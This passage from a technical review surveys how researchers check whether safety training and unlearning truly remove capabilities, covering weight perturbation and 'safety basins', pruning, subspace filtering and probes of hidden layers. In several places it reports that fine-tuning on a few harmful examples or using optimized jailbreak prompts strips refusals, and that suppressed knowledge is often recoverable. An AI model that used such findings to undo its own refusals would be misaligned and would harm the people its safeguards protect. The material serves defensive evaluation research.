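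Then they fine-tuned the NPO models on up to 600 examples of school mathematics or news, both unrelated to biology and cybersecurity. All of the models recovered some of the knowledge. In some cases, most clearly when models that had unlearned biology were fine-tuned on mathematics, those that had unlearned from small samples recovered faster and further than those that had used the whole set. Neither the pairs' similar scores before fine-tuning nor the flat path between them predicted this difference.

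The absence of a barrier is evidence that two models are close. Between an original and a suppressed model, it is reason to suspect that the suppressed behavior can be recovered, but an evaluator cannot learn from it how much training recovery would take or whether the knowledge is still there. A barrier does not guarantee that the knowledge was removed, either. It may come from renumbered units, the order of the training data or a change in some unrelated mechanism, and further training can go around it. Even in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, where barriers were associated with resistance to relearning, weight distance predicted that resistance more reliably.

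## Perturbing the weights to find where safe behavior ends

Interpolation tests only the weights between two models. To explore other directions, an evaluator can start from a single model, change its weights at random, and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Refusals usually survive large random changes, but most of the evidence is against inferring that a model with such a wide safe region around it will also keep its refusals through further training. Nearly all the evidence concerns refusal training in language models.

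### Mapping refusals around one model

The evaluator draws a random number for every weight from a normal distribution, which gives a direction $d$. Some layers have much larger weights than others, so the same raw step could wreck one layer and barely affect another. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale the direction layer by layer:

$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert,$$

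where $\theta_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$. Moving the model to $\theta+\alpha\hat d$ with $\alpha=0.1$ changes each layer by 10 percent of its own length. Peng and colleagues take 20 steps between $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$. This is a wide range, since instruction tuning moved most of the models that Wang measured by less than 5 percent. At each step they repeat the 80-request test from their interpolation study and record the attack success rate, the share of answers that contain no typical refusal phrase.

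A model that writes nonsense also produces no refusal phrases, so the evaluator has to test general ability at every step. In sample answers from Llama 2 7B, the model at $\alpha=-0.25$ solved a word problem about company spending and complied when asked for a tutorial on computer viruses. At $\alpha=0.25$ it refused the tutorial but could no longer solve the word problem. At both ends of the range it answered everything with nonsense. A refusal score alone would count the nonsense as a successful attack and the model at 0.25 as unimpaired.

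Adding noise to a model's weights, like quantizing them, can't give the model new knowledge, so a perturbed model that gives a competent harmful answer must have had the knowledge already. An incompetent answer shows only that the model stopped refusing, not that it still had any expertise. Llama 2's virus tutorial, for example, was fluent but almost meaningless, and it advised starting with the needs of the people one wants to help.

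### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues perturbed the weights of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. As the weights moved away from their original values, each model kept refusing at about its original rate for some distance and then abruptly stopped refusing. They called the region where refusals persist the safety basin. They found the same shape when they moved the weights along two random directions together, when they judged the answers with a classifier instead of a phrase detector, and when they used a second set of requests. Llama 2 13B had a wider basin than the 7B version.

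The edge may be less abrupt than it looks. With 20 steps over the range, neighboring points are about 0.05 apart, so any drop narrower than that looks vertical.

A model's safety basin also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from an early version of Mistral 7B, average safety across nearby weights fell from 74 to 21 on their 100-point scale. For Llama 2, it fell by only 5 points. When they used prompts that other researchers had optimized to defeat Llama 2's refusals, small random changes to the weights made the model safer, presumably because those prompts exploited its exact weights. Mapping a basin with plain requests therefore reveals little about how the model responds to such attacks.

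### What VISAGE measures

To summarize a map in one number, Peng and colleagues define the VISAGE score. Let $S(\alpha)$ be the attack success rate in percent, and $S_{\max}=100$ its highest possible value. For a single direction,

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-a,a)}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\big],\qquad S(\alpha)<S_{\max},$$

with $a=0.5$. They average the score over three random directions, because adding more barely changed the result for Llama 2.

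Taken literally, the condition on the right leaves out every point where all the attacks succeed. Suppose one model refuses everything up to $|\alpha|=0.1$, another refuses everything up to $|\alpha|=0.4$, and each complies with everything beyond its limit. Both have a VISAGE score of 100, but if the average included all points, their scores would be 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the average depth of the basin and suggest width as a separate measure for future work, so a high score does not imply a wide basin.

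VISAGE is meant to predict how much harm fine-tuning will do before anyone runs it, but the paper that proposes it compares only two models. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, attack success on 520 requests rose from 0.2 to 85.2 percent for Llama 2 and from 2.5 to 89.2 percent for Vicuna. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4 and 96.7 percent. The model with the higher score had the lower attack success rate, as predicted, but with two models this would happen half the time by chance, and both had lost nearly all their refusals. Another measurement in the paper gives Vicuna a score of 77.4, which narrows the gap between the two models' scores by a third.

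VISAGE is better at describing damage already done. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000. An example has a large gradient if training on it changes the model's weights a lot.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5 7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success |
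|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, a lower score goes with more successful attacks. This is partly automatic, since VISAGE averages attack success over a region that includes the model itself. Between models, the pattern reversed, as Qwen began with the higher VISAGE score but lost more of its refusals in every comparison. Bach and colleagues set the range of $\alpha$ separately for each model, so the two starting scores may not be comparable, but that is also a problem for ranking models by VISAGE. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise uses the score to compare finished models. Its method left a Qwen model with a score of 56.1, against 21.1 to 32.1 for three alternatives.

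### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was unique to safety, because Llama 2's scores in three academic subjects changed gradually, and sometimes improved slightly, as the weights moved away from their original values. In their study of basin-like landscapes, Chen and colleagues also found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They attribute the disagreement to Peng and colleagues' likelihood-based ability scores, which don't show the basin edges that appear in pass/fail scores.

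Chen and colleagues add noise of the same size to every weight, without rescaling by layer, so their distances aren't comparable with those of Peng and colleagues. On Qwen2.5 7B, the refusal score stayed perfect until the noise reached 0.001 per weight. Mathematics and general knowledge scores held steady up to 0.0015. Coding accuracy fell from 88 to 74 percent at 0.004 and reached zero at 0.006. Inside the basin, the model's behavior was stable but its wording varied. Noisy copies phrased the same refusal in different ways even with all randomness in word choice turned off.

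Chen and colleagues describe the basins as nested, with pretraining creating a broad basin for basic language ability and later training creating narrower ones for specific skills within or near it. The safety basin was about as wide as the basic one in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but much narrower in a Mistral model. A narrow safety basin is more worrying because it is surrounded by weights at which the model keeps its knowledge but no longer refuses harmful requests. Their account of how the basins formed is less well supported than their maps, because all the models they mapped for these abilities had already been through post-training, so they didn't observe a safety basin forming.

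Basin shape varies a good deal with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5B model had no flat floor, and the 32B model's basins were nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from small networks to large ones.

### Random directions and training directions

Chen and colleagues estimate, with 99 percent confidence, that more than 90 percent of random directions leave Qwen2.5 7B's refusals unchanged at one noise level they tested. Along the worst direction they found by optimization, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, so the edge in that direction lies somewhere within that step.

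Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues compared three, scaling each to the same length as the random directions. The direction from Qwen2.5 7B to its developer's long-context version looked much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin. Along the direction of fine-tuning on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly while performance on mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained stable. The safety basin was also much narrower along the direction for learning to write code with hidden security flaws than along the direction for learning to write secure code, although general knowledge was equally stable along both.

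A short calculation explains how a wide basin can coexist with fragile refusals. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random direction and any fixed direction have an average overlap (the absolute cosine of the angle between them) of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step of length 1 moves the model about 0.00001 along any one direction. Chen and colleagues put the radius of Qwen's basin at 251, measured as Euclidean distance between weights, so a random step of that length moves the model only about 0.0024 along any one direction. If refusals fail after a move of 0.05 along some harmful direction, random steps out to the basin's edge will almost never reveal the failure.

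Training can easily reach such places. Chen and colleagues measured a run on harmful examples that moved Qwen's weights by only 0.071, a tiny fraction of the basin's radius but about 30 times as far as a random step of length 251 would typically move them in the same direction. They don't report whether that run broke the model's refusals. Peng and colleagues show that brief harmful fine-tuning can do so, and note that training paths are nearly perpendicular to random directions. When they plotted the path of Llama 2's harmful fine-tuning, they had to use the training direction itself to see the model leave the basin. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept the model inside the basin, with attack success at 0.2 percent.

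Chen and colleagues argue for the inference on the grounds that harmless fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, so it should damage existing abilities no more than random noise does. Their experiments with small GPT-2 models (127 million weights) give this argument some support. They trained the models in six ways and measured the loss on ordinary text, first under noise and then after further training. The method that left the model most resistant to noise also preserved its abilities best in the longest fine-tuning runs.

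However, the numbers don't support the argument at equal distances. For the model with standard training, the strongest noise raised the loss from 3.05 to 7.41, while fine-tuning on web text raised it to 8.53 after moving the weights a hundredth as far. The models also ranked differently under noise and fine-tuning. A model trained with a light form of dropout, which adds noise to the activations during training, resisted weight noise better than the standard model, reaching a loss of only 4.97. After the same fine-tuning on web text, its loss was 10.42, the highest of the six models. These are losses on ordinary text rather than refusal rates, but they show that robustness to noise can fail to predict robustness even to harmless training.

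### A guarantee that covers every direction

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any fine-tuning, including the worst case. Suppose a model with random noise of size $\sigma$ on every weight refuses a share $p$ of harmful requests, averaged over the noise. After fine-tuning has moved the weights a distance $D$, the share with the same noise added is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

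where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that averaging over noise smooths out sharp edges, so the average can't change faster than the noise distribution allows. A larger basin permits a larger $\sigma$, which makes the guarantee stronger.

With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.003$, the guaranteed refusal rate is 61 percent after the weights move 0.003 and 2 percent after they move 0.01. An appendix to the paper uses $\sigma=0.03$ for the same basin, which would raise the guaranteed rate at 0.01 to 83 percent. The harmful run moved the weights 0.071. At that distance, the guaranteed rate is practically zero with the smaller $\sigma$ and 14 percent with the larger one.

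The bound is weak because the basin's radius of 251 is the total length of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while the guarantee extends only a few multiples of $\sigma$. For 7 billion weights, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ is about 84,000 times $\sigma$. Chen and colleagues expect larger models to do better, because their basins are wider and fine-tuning should need to move their weights less, but they acknowledge that current models are not yet large enough for anyone to rely on this. The guarantee also covers only the noisy version of the fine-tuned model, and someone who fine-tunes a model for harmful purposes has no reason to add the noise.

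### AsFT's narrow basin

*AsFT* perturbs the weights along two chosen directions instead of random ones. The alignment direction is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. The harmful direction comes from fine-tuning the chat model on 10 to 500 harmful examples. For each direction, the paper reports the largest $\alpha$ at which the model stayed safe.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
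|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The safe distance is 13 to 67 times longer along the alignment direction. This supports the paper's description of the basin as long and narrow, at least in the plane of these two directions.

The paper goes further and treats every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. That can't be right in general, because almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found random directions safe for some distance. The paper also reports that harmful directions are closer to perpendicular than random ones, with an average cosine of 0.0006 against 0.0085. Both figures are far above the roughly 0.00001 expected for two unrelated directions across all of Llama 2's 7 billion weights, so they may have been calculated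 over smaller parts of the model, and they are weak evidence that harmful directions have a special relation to alignment.

The training method built on this idea nevertheless worked well in the paper's tests. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for movement outside the alignment direction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert C_{\perp}\Delta W\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights, $C_{\perp}$ keeps only the part perpendicular to the alignment direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When Llama 2 learned to classify news from 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them harmful, the share of unsafe answers was 17.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0 percent with AsFT. Accuracy was 84.3 percent in both cases. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not help. Since the perpendicular part covers so much of the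 weight space, some of the benefit may come simply from keeping the weights close to where they started.

### Removing a few critical weights

Pruning also perturbs a model, by setting selected weights to zero. According to *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that removing as little as 3 percent of a model's weights could compromise its safety. This is consistent with the view that refusals withstand random changes to the weights but depend on a small part of the network.

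Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the opposite kind of weight, the kind a model needs in order to write a harmful answer. They had jailbroken models (models whose refusals they had bypassed) answer harmful requests, and gave each weight the score

$$I(W_{ij})=W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

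averaged over the answers, where $L$ is the loss on the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps produce the answer. They then spared any weight that also mattered for ordinary instructions and set the rest of the top-scoring ones to zero.

Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers under eight kinds of jailbreak. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. A model that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text when asked for something harmful. The models mostly kept their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Removing weights chosen from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and other unrelated kinds of harm.

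Safety training seems to create much of this separation. Removing harmful answers by pruning reduced general ability less in chat models than in their base models. Across checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the separation grew gradually during post-training, especially after preference tuning. So safety training may change how a model produces harmful answers as well as whether it refuses. Neither safety training nor pruning erases the knowledge, however. The pruned models could explain why a request was dangerous, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply.

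Training can make refusal less dependent on a few weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed the neurons most important to refusal while training the model to refuse with those that remained. The resulting models withstood pruning attacks much better. *SafeEvo* (2026) searches for small circuits that can produce refusals on their own, even before safety training, and compares the effect of removing their components with that of removing an equal share of random components.

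### Whether safety has its own subspace

If refusals depend on a small, separate part of the weights, a developer might protect that part during fine-tuning or filter harmful changes out of an update afterwards. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, to find the directions that accounted for most of the weight change from each base model to its chat version. They built a second set from base models they had trained only on safe responses.

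They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, on harmful examples, or on a mixture, and kept only the part of each update along the chosen directions. The directions captured about the same share of useful and harmful updates and strengthened the effects of both, so they did not appear to be specific to safety. On Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned on the mixture, keeping the largest half of the directions raised accuracy on math problems from 61 to 65 percent and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. A random subspace of the same size gave 64 percent and 1.57. Removing the largest directions from an update reduced both harmfulness and usefulness.

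Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight updates. In the chat models, the updates from useful and harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with each other than the harmful updates did with the original alignment update. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, and that this fundamentally limits defenses that filter out a subspace.

This is compatible with the pruning results because the two studies measured different things. Orgad and colleagues scored individual weights by their effect on harmful answers and excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much of a training update they contained, regardless of their effect on behavior. A change to 0.001 percent of the weights could greatly affect harmful answers yet contribute almost nothing to the largest directions of an update. Pruning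 also tests only whether a model needs certain weights, which is weaker than testing whether those weights contain the whole mechanism. Orgad and colleagues note that keeping only the critical weights destroys the model.

The pruning results count against the broadest reading of Ponkshe and colleagues' title. A chosen set of weights is a linear subspace, and changing those weights affected harmful answers far more than most other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments still rule out a clean separation along the dominant directions of the updates they examined. Many proposed defenses use these directions.

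The conflict with AsFT is harder to explain. On Llama 2 7B, its penalty cut unsafe answers after fine-tuning on mathematics from 56.0 to 14.4 percent, while accuracy rose slightly, from 23.8 to 26.0 percent. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such improvement in safety on mathematics without a loss of accuracy. One difference is that they removed part of an update after training had finished, whereas AsFT applies its penalty throughout training, so the model can learn the task another way.

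## Probing hidden layers for what the model still encodes

Probing examines a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes from an input, and unlike pruning, it doesn't change the weights. A model that refuses a question or answers it wrongly may still represent the right answer in one of its layers, and a small classifier, called a probe, can often find it when trained on the activations. But a probe can score similarly on a model that was never trained on the unwanted material, so a probe score means little unless it is compared with the score from such a model.

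### Running a probe with controls

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a language model's training data to its answers, describes a typical procedure. The evaluator pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own output where possible. The frozen model processes each pair, and the evaluator records the activations at the last token in every layer. If $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, the probe for that layer is

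$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is correct and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The evaluator picks the layer whose probe does best on a development set and reports that probe's score on a separate test set. Picking the layer on the test set would inflate the score, because the best of several dozen noisy results is usually too high.

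*LUMOS* reports the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers. A probe that gave every answer a high probability would also score well, so an evaluator needs the average for incorrect answers too.

Testing on held-out items matters because a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when $h$ has more entries than there are training examples. In a large model, $h$ has thousands of entries. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows what score to expect by chance. The original model's score shows how readable the information was before suppression, and the reference model's score shows how much a probe can find in a model that never learned the material.

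Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, had to add another control because they were probing for memorized text. They wanted to know whether a language model still encoded passages it could recite, such as the opening of a software license. A probe trained on one passage and a paraphrase of it can simply recognize the words. They therefore trained the probe on several memorized passages and their paraphrases, and tested it on a passage they had left out. They also trained a probe to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorized. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, this probe was right about 80 percent of the time, so wording alone accounted for much of the apparent memory. Their measure subtracts this effect:

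$$g=\text{accuracy}_{\text{memorized vs. paraphrase}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase vs. paraphrase}}.$$

Averaged over layers, $g$ was 0.19 to 0.35 in three pretrained models. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it was 0.32 with trained weights and 0.19 with random weights on the same passages. A random network has memorized nothing, so differences in wording must still contribute to $g$, perhaps more than half of it. The results by layer are more convincing evidence of memorization. In the trained model, $g$ peaked at 0.64 in the fourth of six layers, while in the random network it was highest in the first layer (0.33) and about zero in the last.

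### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. Rupa and Andy tested this by removing the probe's direction $\hat w$ (the vector $w$ scaled to length 1) from the fourth layer's activations:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

At that layer, $g$ fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the passages. The average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.12, so a typical token became at most about 11 percent less likely. The model evidently did not depend on that direction in that layer to recite the text. Later layers also partly rebuilt the signal.

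Other probes do find directions that affect behavior. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained probes to separate toxic from non-toxic comments. When they subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Medium, the average toxicity of its output fell from 0.545 to 0.310 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relearning is another way to check whether a trace has any effect, so after Plantinga and colleagues found traces of German in the hidden layers of their speech models, they tested how fast the models relearned it.

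A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. Suppose two activations each take the value 1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they are equal. No linear probe can get all four cases right, but a small nonlinear classifier can.

A reused probe can also miss information that the model still encodes. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) examined image classifiers trained on a sequence of tasks. Probes for the first task did much worse after the model was trained on a later one, but a linear translation of the activations restored most of their accuracy. Much of the information had moved to different directions, although accuracy did not fully recover with most training methods, which suggests that some of the information was lost. An evaluator should therefore train a new probe on each model rather than apply the original model's probe to the suppressed one.

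### The wrapper account

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually keeps an existing capability and adds a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of it. If the original model computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ occupies only a small part of the network. Removing $g$ should then bring back $f$. Much of the later work builds on this explanation.

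In their main experiment, they trained small transformers to count letters in strings. In the most informative version, nearly all the counting questions in pretraining were about the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get these right by counting the *a*'s and adding one. The models seem to have learned to do this, since they failed on strings without the pattern.

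With the smaller of two learning rates, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and damaged the ability to count *b*. Linear probes could still recover the number of *a*'s from the hidden layers about as well as in the original model. The larger learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate, damaged the old capability more and made the probes less accurate.

Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a* again. This took 100 to 1,000 steps when *b* had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 when it had been rare. A control model that had learned to count only *b* needed 4,500 steps and the larger learning rate. So in the setting with the clearest evidence of a wrapper, the fine-tuned model needed only about a third fewer steps than the control.

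They also ran a more realistic test on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then probed the hidden layers for information about twists. Models pretrained with and without twists provided upper and lower limits for comparison. At the smaller learning rate, none of the three fine-tuning procedures removed a meaningful amount of the information, and the larger rate removed only a little more.

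The relearning results from this test are less clear. After two of the three procedures, the models still put twists in 31 to 69 percent of their stories. The third procedure reduced the share to 12 percent, the same as in a model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56 percent in the fine-tuned model (at the larger learning rate) and 31 percent in the model pretrained without twists. After 3,000 steps, the shares were 75 and 81 percent. Nearly all the published percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories.

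These experiments show that fine-tuning can leave an old capability nearly intact and add only a small change on top of it. However, the counting task made this result likely, because the model could solve the new task by adding one to the old answer. The experiments do not establish whether safety training works in the same way.

### What safety training changes inside a model

Some of the same researchers studied this question in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). They built an artificial language in which each request pairs an operation with an object, because whether "design" is safe depends on whether its object is a bicycle or a bomb. They trained small transformers to carry out the requests, then used supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning with DPO, or a form of unlearning to teach them to give a fixed null response to the unsafe ones,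 and compared the three methods.

All three methods changed the feed-forward weights only slightly, and the changes mainly affected unsafe requests. They pushed the activations for these requests toward directions $x$ for which $Wx=0$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, so the layer added almost nothing to the computation. The activations for safe and unsafe requests also formed separate clusters. Jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those of safe requests, so the changes did not affect how the model processed them.

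If this is right, safety training adds a mechanism that blocks certain inputs and leaves the model's underlying processing intact. The artificial setting may make this mechanism look simpler than it is, since real refusals take many forms and the models here had to learn only one. Similar patterns appeared in tests of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But these tests compared base models with chat models, which had also learned to follow instructions, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

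Work on toxic language has produced a disagreement about how localized such changes are. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_i m_i\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron $i$ and $m_i$ is that neuron's activation on the current input. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by lowering $m_i$ for a few neurons whose vectors promote toxic words.

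Yang and colleagues tested this in four language models. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO values and measured how much the toxicity of the output fell. This reproduced 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and 16.5 percent in Mistral 7B, but only about 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced the toxicity signal, and the others increased it.

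When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts, the models became less toxic than after DPO in two cases and nearly as non-toxic in the other two. This result supports their view that the effect is spread out, but the test's design partly explains it, since they left out every neuron that pushed the other way.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the original machinery survives. Yang and colleagues found that the vectors $v_i$ had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO, so each neuron still contributed almost the same content when active. This supports the wrapper account's claim that fine-tuning changes little, but not its claim that the change is confined to a few neurons. An evaluator therefore can't expect to find the suppression by looking for a few altered neurons.

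### How long erasure takes

Even if fine-tuning at first suppresses a behavior, continuing it for long enough might erase what the model still encodes about that behavior. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six. The other three no longer appeared, but nothing in the training penalized them.

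The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted expansions. To find out whether they still recognized them, Luo and colleagues replaced an allowed expansion in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the hidden activations:

$$q=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, $\hat h$ is the standardized list of activations, and $d$ is its length. A value near 1 means the model treats the two expansions as equivalent. The value stayed near 1 until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer than it took to suppress the behavior. Linear probes gave equivalent results. The models were also still using this information, since they predicted the next allowed symbol almost as well as possible when deleted expansions appeared earlier in a sequence.

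Suppression time was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the time until the representations decayed was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppress a behavior but quadruples the time to erase the representations that support it. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow erasure to random drift in the weights. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, made the representations start to decay earlier, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented their decay. This fits the results from image classifiers, where methods that moved the weights further were better at preventing relearning.

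Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model they trained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one of the two languages. They did not use a forget loss, so the timing may differ for methods that push the model away from unwanted material.

### Image classes that remain separable

The clearest measurements of active unlearning come from image classifiers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, 2026) made classifiers unlearn whole classes of pictures, then trained linear probes on the last hidden layer using labeled pictures from every class. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy on the forgotten classes. In their normal output, all the models except the original classified fewer than 6 percent of the pictures from these classes correctly, and most got none right. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. SalUn is a version of random relabeling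 that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Reference | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Random relabeling | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
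| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

Random relabeling reduced the output accuracy on CIFAR-10's forgotten class from 94 percent to zero, but the probe was still right 92.5 percent of the time. On the reference model, which never saw the class, the probe was right 77.4 percent of the time (second row). As in Dehghani and colleagues' relearning test, features learned from the other classes also separate the missing one, and the probe learns the label from its own training data. Only the 15 points above the reference model are therefore evidence of retained information. For SCRUB and NegGrad+, the probe scored no higher than it did on the reference model.

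On CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, the reference model scored higher than every unlearned model and even the original model. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the result for a single class is noisy. When the models forgot many classes, the reference model had fewer related images to learn from, and its score dropped. All the unlearned models then scored above it, by 24 to 27 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The evidence that unlearning left class information behind is therefore stronger when the forgotten classes made up more of the training data.

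Gao and colleagues also found how a model can stop predicting a class while its hidden layers still encode it. A classifier's last layer holds one vector of weights for each class, which normally points toward the average activations for that class. After unlearning, the forgotten class's vector no longer pointed that way, while the others stayed nearly aligned. When the researchers applied random relabeling to the last layer alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10's forgotten class still fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher than when they changed the whole network. This left every hidden feature identical to the original model's, so accuracy on a class can fall to zero without any change in what the hidden layers encode.

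In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also scored each method by how far its probe accuracy exceeded that of a retrained model. They studied networks split between several organizations, which exchange hidden activations and could therefore run such probes. The probe only had to tell the forgotten class from the rest, and on retrained models it scored 54 to 83 percent across six datasets. On chest X-rays, Boundary Unlearning reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe scored 94.7 percent, about 15 points above the retrained model. Running the method for 20 times as long left the excess at about 16 points, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 89 to 68 percent.

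A negative excess can simply mean that unlearning damaged the model. Another method scored 9 points below the retrained model on the X-rays, but it had also reduced accuracy on the retained classes from 93 to 34 percent.

When Yu and colleagues removed a random 5 or 10 percent of the images instead of a whole class, probes for the removed images scored about 50 percent for every method, no better than guessing. The models may still have encoded those images, since Siddiqui and colleagues revived individual forgotten images by training on others. A linear probe can detect a class because its members share features, but membership in the training set may not correspond to any single direction in the activations.

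A comparison with one retrained model doesn't show how much retrained models differ from one another, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They compared models using centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. For pictures of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84. Every unlearned model scored below this range when compared with the retrained models. The model unlearned with SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set, scored 0.60, barely above the original model's 0.58.

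They then trained several of these models further on five pictures of the forgotten class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90 percent accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes over the data. SSD's models needed 25 to 35 passes. Of the methods in this test, Amnesiac had left the hidden layers least similar to those of a retrained model, with a similarity of 0.09, yet its models never reached 90 percent in three runs. A mismatch with the retrained model therefore shows that unlearning did something different from retraining, but not whether the model will easily relearn the forgotten class.

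### Recovering text from hidden states

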